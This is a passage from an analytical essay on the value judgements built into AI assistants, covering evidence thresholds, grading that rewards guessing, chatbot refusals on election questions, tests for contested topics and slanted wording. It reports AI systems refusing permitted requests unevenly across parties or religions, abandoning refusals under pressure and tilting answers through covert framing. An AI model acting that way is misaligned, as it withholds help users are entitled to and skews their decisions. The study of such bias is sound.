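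The rule also doesn't prove that whoever sets a threshold holds the matching values. Betz imagines a scientist who makes such choices by rolling a die, and doubts that this commits her to any particular moral view. A developer who picked 0.8 because it looked sensible might also deny holding such a view. But users would still miss warnings that a more cautious developer, with a threshold of 0.2, would have given them. Douglas bases her argument on responsibility for such effects. She argues that scientists, like anyone else, should consider the harm their errors could foreseeably cause, whether or not they had any values in mind when they chose.

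Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, defend value-free science against the criticism that evidence alone can set a threshold only arbitrarily. They argue that social values have the same difficulty. In the example, it is indeed hard to say why a false warning should count as four times as bad as a missing one rather than three. But changing the ratio to three only lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.75, and the assistant would still stay silent at 0.6. Values can therefore determine whether the user gets a warning even when they are too vague to give an exact threshold.

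### Leaving the decision to the user

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting any, and leave other people to act on those probabilities.

His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the probability that the batch is safe is 0.97, the physician's threshold is 0.999 and the vet's is 0.9. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis gives the physician bad guidance, and one who rejects it gives the vet bad guidance. Always using the strictest threshold doesn't help, because the scientist would then reject a batch that is safe enough for the vet. If the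 scientist reports 0.97, each of them can make the right decision.

Jeffrey's argument suits assistants even better than scientists, because an assistant's users differ so much. A user with liver disease and a healthy user who wants one good night's sleep can both use an estimate of "about 60%". *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) gives another reason to leave the consequences of error to whoever makes the decision. If scientists and policymakers both allow for those consequences, the final decision may be skewed. For example, a cautious user might stop taking any remedy with a probability of harm above 70%. If the assistant has raised its estimate from 60% to 80% to be on the safe side, she will stop taking this one, although by her own standard she should have continued.

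Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it looks very different from ordinary science, where physics textbooks state laws without probabilities. If an assistant put a percentage after every sentence, its answers would be almost unreadable. Many users would also find 60% hard to act on, especially if they had asked because they did not know what to do.

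He mentions the alternative of making a separate decision for each person who needs one. This is easier for an assistant than for a scientist, because an assistant writes a separate answer for every user. But it must know what is at stake for that user and adjust its threshold correctly. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested whether models could make this adjustment when given the stakes as numbers, and found that they still made poor decisions at some levels of risk. Newer models may do better. In ordinary conversation, however, users seldom give the stakes as numbers, and a user with liver disease may mention it only in passing or not at all.

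Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, so the original problem returns. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's argument among the most serious objections to his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

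Rudner's objection is correct for assistants, but it matters less than it first appears to. If the assistant says there is a 60% chance that the remedy is harmful when the evidence supports only 30%, it misleads users whose thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.6, while everyone else acts as they would have anyway. A flat statement that the remedy is harmful could mislead every user who believes it and whose threshold is above 0.3. Reporting a probability therefore reduces the effect of the developer's judgement without eliminating it, because somebody still has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to give to users.

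Developers can improve these estimates through training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had models state their confidence with each answer. They rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty called the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Stating 0.9 or 0.3 raises the average to 0.33. The average penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. The method improved the models' accuracy and the match between their confidence and their results.

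This is about as close to a value-free target as training gets, since the score doesn't depend on which answer anyone would prefer. But it penalises a wrong answer about a liver no more than one about a football match. A developer who thinks medical errors matter more would have to weight them more heavily, which would again require a judgement about how bad different errors are.

### Judgements behind the probability

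Douglas argues that scientists also take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

Researchers first have to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as an effect. A stricter level results in fewer false alarms but more missed effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation that costs industry money, while missed effects lead to weak regulation that endangers public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

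Researchers then have to classify what they see. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The 1990 team, working at the request of the paper industry, had seven experts, who settled disagreements by majority vote. Dioxins will look safer if a pathologist classes every borderline growth as harmless, and more dangerous if the pathologist classes them all as cancer. The 1990 count led the state of Maine to relax its rules.

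Hiding which rats had received dioxin could not fully prevent this, because the slides from the two highest doses showed other liver damage that the pathologists recognised. Douglas still supports such precautions.

Jeffrey's scientist can therefore report a probability without making a value judgement only if nobody made such a judgement while producing the data. An assistant that puts the risk from the sleeping remedy at 60% relies on studies in which researchers made choices like these. Its developers make more of them when they decide which answers to mark as correct in training. A grader marking an answer to "Is this remedy safe?" must first decide what "safe" means. If the remedy harms one user in 50,000, the probability that it ever causes harm is 1, but many people would still call it safe.

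Philosophers have started to apply inductive risk to computer programs that face this kind of vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 manuscript by Nadia and Ton Blackshaw on vagueness, values and inductive risk in software that plans how to make chemicals. At PhAI (2025), a conference on the philosophy of AI, Susana Reis proposed a framework for value-laden decisions in machine learning that goes beyond inductive risk. A broader framework seems sensible because some of these decisions are about what a word should mean, not how much error to tolerate.

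### How grading sets one threshold for everyone

A developer can set a model's threshold for asserting a claim by choosing how to grade its answers, without discussing the consequences of wrong or withheld answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain by guessing and has nothing to lose. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this grading it still scores better on average than "I don't know".

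They propose penalising wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, a correct one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero when p is greater than k / (k + 1). It is the same threshold rule, with c1 = k and c2 = 1.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer when confidence exceeds | A model with a confidence of 0.6 |
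|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Answers |
| 1 | 0.5 | Answers |
| 3 | 0.75 | Says "I don't know" |
| 9 | 0.9 | Says "I don't know" |

Ordinary grading therefore implies that a confident falsehood does no harm. A model trained to do well on such tests learns to act as if this were true, though probably nobody at an AI company believes it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that tests reward models for guessing, though they do not directly cause false answers.

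A penalty that a developer chooses once can affect the answers of every copy of a model, whereas a doctor who reassures people too quickly affects only her own patients. The same threshold may therefore apply to someone playing a quiz and someone deciding whether to go to hospital. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, suggested in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the threshold could change with the context. Developers would then have to decide which contexts call for more caution, and how much.

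They could also tell the model and its users what the threshold is, so that anyone who disagrees with it at least knows what to object to. The United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* describes test instructions that ask for an answer only above 75% confidence and state the three-point penalty for a wrong answer.

Using the same penalty for every claim is neutral in procedure. At a threshold of 0.75, the model would assert neither that the sleeping remedy is harmful nor that it is safe. But a user who hears "I don't know" will probably keep taking it, much as if the model had called it safe. The same rule would hold back both a warning about a dangerous product and an unproven accusation against a harmless one, and people will disagree about whether it matters more to give the warning or to avoid the accusation.

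### Hedging until a claim is beyond reasonable doubt

Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, concludes that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form. Betz offers one of the strongest defences of it. He accepts that a scientist who must answer yes or no on uncertain evidence has to choose which errors to risk, but denies that scientists have to answer that way. He argues that they can always weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range instead of a single figure, report what several models predict, say what follows if one accepts a certain rate of error, or say only that something is possible.

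Betz cites the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. The guidance lists six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to one for which scientists can calculate a full set of probabilities, and recommends a kind of statement for each. For example, scientists who know only that a quantity will rise should say so without guessing by how much.

Douglas anticipated this defence in a 2009 book, objecting that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so someone must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can hedge further until their statement is as secure as facts everyone relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. Betz's reply is better than Jeffrey's because it does not require a probability to report.

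"Beyond reasonable doubt" is also a threshold. William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the probability of guilt must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, to convict. *In the Space of Reasonable Doubt* also starts from decision theory, and extends the notion from the courts to decisions in general. But Betz's standard is so high, and so widely shared, that people with very different values would accept the same claims under it. The sleeping-remedy warning would fail this standard, while "studies have not ruled out liver damage" would pass.

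The harder problem for an assistant is that several hedged claims can all be beyond reasonable doubt and still lead the user to different choices. "No study has proved that this remedy damages the liver" encourages her to take the remedy, while a hedged warning about liver damage discourages her. A long report can include both claims and explain the evidence behind them. Betz is writing about advice to policymakers, who can read such a report and have staff to question its authors.

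Now suppose the user is standing in a pharmacy and asks for a one-sentence answer. The assistant could fit both claims into it, but this would not help her much, since both would also be true of many harmless products. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results, and a single sentence is a very restrictive form.

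Betz's method is still a good option here, because it lets scientists make their advice conditional on a value. The assistant could say, "If you'd rather sleep badly than take an uncertain risk with your liver, don't buy it." This answer is short, asserts nothing that the evidence doesn't support, and lets her weigh poor sleep against the risk herself. The developer's judgement affects only which risks the assistant mentions. But if she insists on a yes or no, the assistant can't include a condition, so it must either decline to answer or apply a threshold that someone else has chosen for her.

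## Deciding what to refuse and what to call contested

Having the assistant decline to answer does not free a developer from choosing for the user, because someone has to decide which requests it declines. Someone also has to decide which questions are contested, meaning that the assistant presents several views and endorses none. Both decisions affect who gets help and whose opinions are presented.

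### Who loses by a refusal

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a West Virginia voter named Adam Johnson spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), he remembered that an earlier attempt to discuss politics had ended with "I can't help you with that." This time ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races, which get little news coverage.

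A refusal harms these voters the most, but it also affects the candidates. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a race for county treasurer, and 700 already know something about the incumbent but only 200 know anything about the challenger. If the assistant refuses, the number who know about the incumbent stays 500 higher. If it describes both candidates equally well, all 1,000 know about both, so 800 more people know about the challenger and 300 more know about the incumbent.

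Both policies treat the candidates alike, but the first preserves the incumbent's advantage and the second removes it. Which effect is fairer depends on how the incumbent got the advantage, for example by earning it through years of public work or by owning the local newspaper. Silence would help the challenger instead if the 700 knew the incumbent mainly for a scandal.

Refusal can do harm even when there are no opposing sides. Fisher and colleagues give an example in which a refusal keeps a minority group from learning about its rights.

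Answering a question about candidates can still favor the better-known one. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. According to the response, her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less on the subject, and ChatGPT had avoided assigning her generic Democratic views. The answer was honest, but it described the challenger in less detail.

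### Refusing one side more than the other

An assistant's refusals can give it a slant even if every answer it writes is fair. Suppose 100 users want leaflets for a higher minimum wage and 100 want leaflets for a lower one. If the assistant refuses 10 of the first group and 40 of the second, it writes 90 leaflets for a higher wage and 60 for a lower one. A tester who graded only the leaflets might find them equally good and miss the problem. An assistant that criticised Christianity on request but declined to criticise Islam would have the same fault.

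Refusing more often does not cure this. *LLMs as voting advice machines* gives the results of asking 12 models for voting recommendations, including these five:

| Model | Refused | Recommended Democrats | Recommended Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52.5% | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
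| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.7% | 45.0% | 48.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash refused most often, and all its recommendations were for the Democrats. Grok 4.1 Fast refused least and split its recommendations almost evenly between the parties. The models tended to answer only when a voter's views fitted a party very closely, so Gemini 3 Flash may have required a closer fit for Republicans than for Democrats. The test's Democratic voters may also have been easier to classify, but GPT-5.2 split its recommendations evenly, which makes a large imbalance of that kind less likely.

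Newer models have since replaced most of these, and a model's results do not necessarily describe the chatbot built on it. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points out that consumer products add system instructions, search tools and a memory of earlier conversations. A program that queries the model through the developer interface usually bypasses these additions.

### How firmly chatbots declined in 2026

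Researchers at Princeton University tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension ask it questions for them. One question was which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the cost of living mattered most to the voter. ChatGPT set out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user. It made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to such questions.

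Other tests found much weaker refusals. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all declined at first to recommend candidates. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list matching their politics, and all but Gemini eventually supplied one.

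Yale researchers watched about 2,500 people use chatbots as they normally would, and 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") reports that when users had not described their views, only Grok recommended candidates at all regularly, in 14% of conversations. When users had described their views, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

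The gap between Princeton's 2 in 576 and Yale's 79% probably comes mostly from how people asked. The Princeton questions gave one priority in one message, while many of the Yale participants explained their positions over a longer conversation. The researchers may also have counted different things as a recommendation.

The timing or the grammar of a question may matter too. About a week after the vote, the Princeton team asked 167 users' ChatGPT accounts whom they should have voted for. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. When asked about corporate corruption in Texas, it named the Democratic candidate and gave a table of only his positions. These figures are preliminary, and 34 answers are too few to show much about any partisan lean in ChatGPT's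 answers. The priorities in the questions may also have suited one party better.

Tim Chambers, whose firm tests chatbots on election questions, calls a refusal "leaky" if the chatbot abandons it when pressed. Users who rephrase their question then get an answer that users who accept the first refusal do not. This does not divide users by party, but it would have a political effect if one party's supporters were more practised at getting round refusals.

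It is less clear that the chatbots were wrong to give way. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, told NPR that chatbots should explain where candidates stand and not recommend anyone. But the reporters had asked for the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion, which is a question about where candidates stand. The list became voting advice only because the user planned to vote from it. To refuse, Claude would have had to withhold facts because of how the user planned to use them.

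Recommending a candidate takes more judgement when a voter's views favour different candidates. Johnson usually votes Republican, but he has left-wing views on immigration and won't vote for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement. An assistant would have to decide how much each of these matters, or ask him, to recommend one candidate.

### Who gains when an assistant answers

If a developer lets the assistant recommend parties to avoid the drawbacks of refusal, different parties will benefit. In January 2026 a Spanish team asked five chatbots, in four languages, 61 questions such as "Which party should I vote for if my main concern is housing?" Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot refused in more than 90%.

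The chatbots recommended the Socialist party, PSOE, most often in every language. They mentioned the conservative People's Party in 96.3% of cases but recommended it far less often. Someone whose main concern is housing might want rent controls or fewer building regulations. The question did not include that preference, so a chatbot that recommended a party had to add its own assumption about what good housing policy is.

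A user who states her positions removes some of this difficulty, but not all. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that during Japan's lower-house election in February 2026, five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in response to left-leaning policy positions. It attributes the results to which sources the models could access. If so, a party could gain recommendations over a rival with similar policies by publishing more of its material where chatbots can read it.

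These results support refusing all requests to name a party or candidate. This keeps one company from steering a large number of votes at once, and people on every side can test whether the model refuses consistently. But it leaves voters in obscure races worse off if they have nobody else to ask. Describing the candidates without choosing between them helps those voters, but it does not remove all slant. Before the vote, the Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT hardly ever named a candidate, yet using a person's chat history still moved its answers slightly towards that person's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

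### Three tests for a contested question

An assistant that does answer must still either give one conclusion or present several views. Teachers face the same choice, and philosophers of education have proposed different tests for making it. Under the simplest test, a question is contested if enough people dispute the answer. A stricter test counts only disagreement among informed people.

The British philosopher Michael Hand defends another test, which he takes from Robert Dearden. On this view, a question is contested only if people can hold opposing answers without going against reason. If the arguments clearly favour one answer, the teacher should teach that answer, however many people reject it. Hand thinks schools should help pupils to believe things for good reasons. A teacher who presents a settled question as open misleads pupils about how strong the reasons are, and an assistant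 can mislead its users in the same way.

One can compare the tests by applying them to an empirical question, whether childhood vaccines cause autism, and a moral one, whether it is wrong for two adults of the same sex to have a sexual relationship. Hand has written about the moral question.

| Test | Vaccines and autism | Same-sex relationships |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree | Contested | Contested |
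| Informed people disagree | Settled | Contested |
| Reason does not settle it | Settled | Settled, according to Hand |

Many people dispute the answer to each question, so both pass the first test. Medical researchers have compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no link between vaccination and autism, which settles the first question among informed people. But theologians and philosophers who know the arguments about same-sex relationships still disagree. Hand examined the main arguments that such relationships are wrong, concluded that none succeeds, and argued that schools should teach that there is nothing wrong with same-sex relationships.

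Depending on the test, a developer would therefore present several views on both questions, on only one or on neither. But the tests often agree. Whether to raise the minimum wage is contested under the first two tests and very probably under the third, while the boiling point of water is settled under all of them.

Public disagreement is the easiest test to apply, because a poll can measure it. But the developer has to choose whom to poll. Large majorities accept same-sex relationships in some countries and condemn them in others, so a developer with users in both must decide whether a question can be settled in one country and contested in another. It must also decide how much disagreement makes a question contested. If 5% is enough, a campaign that convinces one person in twenty can make any question count as contested, however bad its arguments.

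Testing for informed disagreement prevents this, but the developer has to judge who is informed. People broadly agree on what expertise is relevant to vaccines but not to moral questions, where a developer who counts only secular philosophers will get a different result from one who also counts theologians. Informed people can also be wrong together. In 1800 many educated people defended slavery, so an assistant built then under this test would have presented slavery as an open question.

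Hand's test could have avoided that mistake, because it depends on the quality of the arguments, not on how many people accept them. But somebody has to judge the arguments, so this test relies more than the others on the developer's own judgement. A Catholic theologian would probably say that Hand dismissed Catholic arguments too quickly. A teacher who follows Hand's conclusion influences one class, whereas a company that follows it gives its own moral verdict to users everywhere and presents it as what reason requires.

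### What OpenAI and Anthropic treat as open

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general rules for this decision, and both revise them. In the 2025 versions of its rules, called the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to answer factual questions from the evidence. When a topic has several perspectives, the models should describe the significant ones, give the best arguments for each, and pay more attention to those with better evidence. On moral questions, they should by default explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance.

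OpenAI makes an exception for straightforward moral questions. Its models should not present all moral views as equally valid, and should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI therefore treats the morality of abortion as open and the morality of slavery as settled. It treats factual questions as settled based on evidence, whereas its moral exception relies largely on basic human rights.

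This resembles another test that Hand considered and rejected. Under that test, a moral question is settled if the public values of a liberal democracy settle it. The test gives developers something to consult besides their own conclusions, but it gives no reason to accept its answers to people who reject those values, such as those who believe that people are born into higher and lower castes.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people with opposing beliefs. By default, Claude does not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as an example of such a question and the roundness of the earth as an example of a settled one.

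Anthropic's rule thus starts from disagreement among informed people, and the word "reasonable" adds something like Hand's test. The result depends on who counts as reasonable. If a religious opponent of same-sex relationships does, Claude should probably give several views on that question, because the disagreement comes from differing values. If he doesn't, the rule treats the question as settled. Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls, whose idea of reasonable disagreement is the best known, deliberately left the word vague.

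Anthropic has said that it trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's election policy says that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users. Before either rule can be applied, somebody has to decide which viewpoints deserve a hearing.

### Drawing the line by a public rule

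A developer could accept all of this and still argue, with good reason, that a public test applied the same way to every question is less partisan than deciding case by case. Someone who judges each question separately can favour one side without noticing, because there is usually a plausible reason for each decision. A general test makes this harder. If abortion is open because informed people disagree about it on moral grounds, the death penalty is open too, whatever the developer thinks of either.

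A published rule also lets outsiders check whether a model follows it. The Princeton researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had become more likely to name candidates because the election was over or because their questions were in the past tense. If OpenAI had published a precise rule for such requests, the researchers could have compared the answers with it and reported any breach.

Refusals are easier to check than decisions about what to call contested. A tester can ask for a leaflet for each side of an issue and count the refusals. But a question like "Is abortion wrong?" has no opposing version, so the tester has to compare different subjects. For example, the tester can ask whether the company required as much evidence to treat a question about policing as settled as it did for one about climate change. People can reasonably disagree about whether two such questions are comparable.

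Fixed rules have other drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues discuss having a developer sort political questions with a decision tree written in advance. They find this transparent and easy to reproduce, but also rigid and open to bias in its design. A rule against discussing candidates could stop an assistant from telling a voter which offices are on her ballot. Allowing exceptions would help her but bring back some of the case-by-case judgement the rule was meant to remove.

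The developer also has to choose among the three tests, and can see in advance how each applies to well-known disputes. The public-disagreement test classes the view that same-sex relationships are wrong as one side of a contested question, and Hand's test, as he applies it, does not. A developer could therefore pick the test that gives the results it wants and then apply it consistently.

A developer could make this less likely by asking people with opposing politics to agree on a test before they work out its results, which would be fairer than choosing one alone. But some of them will think an assistant owes respect to every widely held view, while others will think it owes users the best-supported answer even when most people reject it. The developer cannot publish a test without taking a position on this moral disagreement.

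## Choosing words, order and emphasis

An assistant that presents every view on a contested question still has to put those views in some order and choose what to call things. These choices can favour one side even if every sentence is true.

### How a true answer can tilt

Suppose a city raised its minimum wage, and good research found that this increased low-paid workers' earnings by 6% and led restaurants to cut 200 jobs. An assistant could report the findings in either of these ways:

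- "Although 200 restaurant jobs were lost, the new law gave the city's lowest-paid workers a 6% rise."
- "Although earnings went up by 6%, the new law wiped out 200 restaurant jobs."

Both sentences include the same two findings, but a clause that starts with "although" reads as a concession, so the first sentence makes the pay rise look more important and the second the lost jobs. The first also presents the law as the cause of the pay rise but not of the job losses, while the second does the reverse. The assistant could tilt either version further by adding "though economists dispute this" to only one of the figures when both are equally disputed.

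A developer can reduce this kind of slant without taking a view on minimum wages. For example, the assistant could write, "The new law raised the earnings of the lowest-paid by 6% and led restaurants to cut 200 jobs." This describes both effects in the same way, but one still comes first. Randomizing the order would balance the assistant's answers as a group, though each answer would still put one effect first.

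Nouns are harder to make neutral. The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) notes that Republicans talk about the "death tax" and "gun control", and Democrats about the "estate tax" and "gun safety". "Estate tax" is the name in US law, which gives an assistant a non-partisan reason to use it. But an opponent of the tax could reply that legislators chose that name, and that it leaves out his main objection, that a death triggers the tax.

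Other words describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an employer "exploitative" describes the pay and conditions and condemns them. An assistant could instead write that the employer pays $8 an hour to people who have no other offers. This is more precise, but a union organiser might say it omits the most important point, that the employer is doing something wrong.

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that the language people use to explain what others do and feel is continuous with the language they use to judge it. If so, removing every evaluation from an account of human conduct would also remove some of the explanation. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies Taylor's ideas to chatbots and worries about who controls their vocabulary. People can challenge each other's evaluative words and revise their own, but a chatbot can't contest its developer's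 ban on a word, and users often don't know the ban exists.

### One disputed term and its substitutes

Americans do not agree on what to call people who live in the United States without legal permission. The Associated Press, a news agency whose stylebook many American newspapers follow, has defended two positions on this.

The Associated Press (AP) used to recommend "illegal immigrant". According to Immigration Impact, the editor Tom Kent argued in an AP memo that "undocumented" and "unauthorized" obscure a "legal reality". La Prensa San Diego reports that 24 scholars disputed the AP's claim that its term was accurate and neutral. They argued that people judge who is "illegal" by unreliable signs such as language, religion and appearance. The campaign group Define American objected that actions can be illegal but people cannot.

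In April 2013 the AP dropped the term "illegal immigrant" and told reporters to apply "illegal" only to actions. According to Pew Research Center (2013), the AP said the term was imprecise and labelled a large group too broadly. Nonprofit Quarterly's *AP Stylebook Under Fire for Rejecting Term Illegal Immigrant* describes the change as part of an effort to use more neutral language, and reports that the conservative Media Research Center called it "politically-correct mumble". Judicial Watch, another conservative group, described the change as self-censorship in *Media Self Censorship Ban Illegal Immigrant*.

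Other guides go further than the AP. The Women's Media Center's *illegal alien/illegals/illegal immigrant* says never to use "alien" in this context and lists alternatives such as "unauthorized immigrant", the US Census Bureau's term.

| Term | Who objects, or could object | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal alien | Women's Media Center | "Alien" is never a fair word for these people |
| Illegal immigrant | Immigrants' advocates, and the AP since 2013 | It labels a person, not an action |
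| Undocumented immigrant | The AP before 2013 | It obscures the breach of the law |
| Unauthorized immigrant | The AP before 2013 | It obscures the breach of the law |
| Immigrant living in the country illegally | Conservative groups | It avoids the plain term for political reasons |
| Immigrant | Supporters of stricter enforcement | It omits the legal status that the dispute is about |

The other side could also object to the AP's substitute. It still contains the word "illegally", so the scholars' point about how people guess who has broken the law applies to it too.

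### What happened when the AP dropped the term

The AP's decision created something close to an experiment, which the economist Milena Djourelova studied. Many newspapers print AP reports with few or no changes, so their readers suddenly saw "illegal immigrant" less often, while the change was less abrupt for other people. *Media persuasion through slanted language*, an earlier version of her study, found that the number of articles using the term fell by 28% in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to other outlets.

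*Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) compared opinion before and after the ban in counties whose newspapers had relied on the AP to different degrees. The main analysis covered about 192,000 survey respondents in 2,143 counties. Suppose support for more border security fell by 3.0 percentage points in a county with average reliance on the AP, and by 3.8 points in one whose reliance was one standard deviation higher. The method would attribute the extra 0.8 points to the ban.

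The actual estimate was also 0.8 points, or about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The effect was strongest among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants. According to Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023), the ban had no detectable effect on how people voted.

Several checks support the view that the word change caused the shift in opinions on immigration. The amount, slant and sentiment of the AP's immigration coverage did not otherwise change with the ban. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that changed its wording later and less abruptly, did not produce the same result. Opinions on abortion, gay marriage and seven other subjects did not shift either.

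However, AP reporters mostly stopped mentioning legal status, so readers lost information as well as a label. Djourelova also collected survey experiments by other researchers. Four compared "undocumented" with "illegal" immigrants. Two of these found no effect, and two found that "undocumented" reduced negative or restrictive views by 8% to 9%. One of the four also compared "immigrants" with "illegal immigrants" and found a 29% reduction. The plainest word in the table, "immigrants", may therefore change opinion most.

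An effect of 0.8 points over several years of news coverage suggests that a developer who picks a term for millions of users could shift opinion slightly without making any argument, though it is not evidence that one answer from an assistant would change anyone's mind.

### Users' words and neutral summaries

Users often choose the term themselves, and their choice can change the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models two versions of each political question that differed only in their disputed terms. Answers tended to shift towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

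The average shift was smallest on immigration, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and largest on the war in Gaza, at 1.10. Some of the shift may be reasonable, because the paired terms were not always exact synonyms. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used questions from national election surveys as their closest approximation to neutral wording. But surveys can also contain disputed terms. A different survey, used in Djourelova's study, asked about "illegal immigrants" both before and after the AP's ban.

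A developer has to decide whether the assistant should repeat a user's term. If it does, people on opposite sides of an issue get answers in different vocabularies. If it replies to a question about the "death tax" by discussing the "estate tax", the user may feel that it has corrected their politics.

Models can be fairly even when someone else has already chosen the facts. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 political events. They used another model to measure how similar each summary was to a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly closer to the right than the others, but the largest average difference between two models was 0.005, on a scale with a maximum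 of 1. However, a single score for a whole text could easily miss a misplaced caveat. The test also left out many of the choices an assistant makes when it answers from scratch, because journalists at centrist outlets had already made them.

### Comparing answers about opposing subjects

One caveat in one answer proves little, because there is usually a good reason for it. The pattern shows only when someone compares answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested models in this way. They call the tilt that results from uneven rhetoric or uneven help "covert political bias", and list 38 techniques that produce it, in seven categories. The examples here apply one technique from each category to the minimum wage:

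| Category | Technique | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | Cherry-picking | Reporting the higher pay but not the lost jobs |
| Framing and emphasis | Burying a point | Mentioning the lost jobs only in the middle of a long paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | Uneven hedging | "Pay rose, and some jobs may arguably have gone" |
| Agency and causality | Hiding the agent | "Jobs were lost" for "Restaurants cut jobs" |
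| Sourcing and authority | Uneven labels | "A respected economist" against "a business lobbyist" |
| Rhetorical deflection | Straw man | "Opponents think the low-paid deserve nothing" |
| Epistemic double standards | Selective nuance | Calling only the inconvenient evidence "complicated" |

The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Five prompt templates ask the model to describe each subject as good, bad, right or wrong, or to argue that it is. This gives 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 matched pairs of prompts.

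In one pair, GPT-5.5 received the same request twice, once to criticise Islam and once to criticise Christianity. It listed ten kinds of harm by Christianity, including colonialism, sexual shame and the covering up of abuse. For Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws, movements and interpretations. It blamed Christian teaching and institutions directly but mostly separated Islam from the harms it described. Its closing reminder that Muslims are diverse was also longer than the one it gave about Christians.

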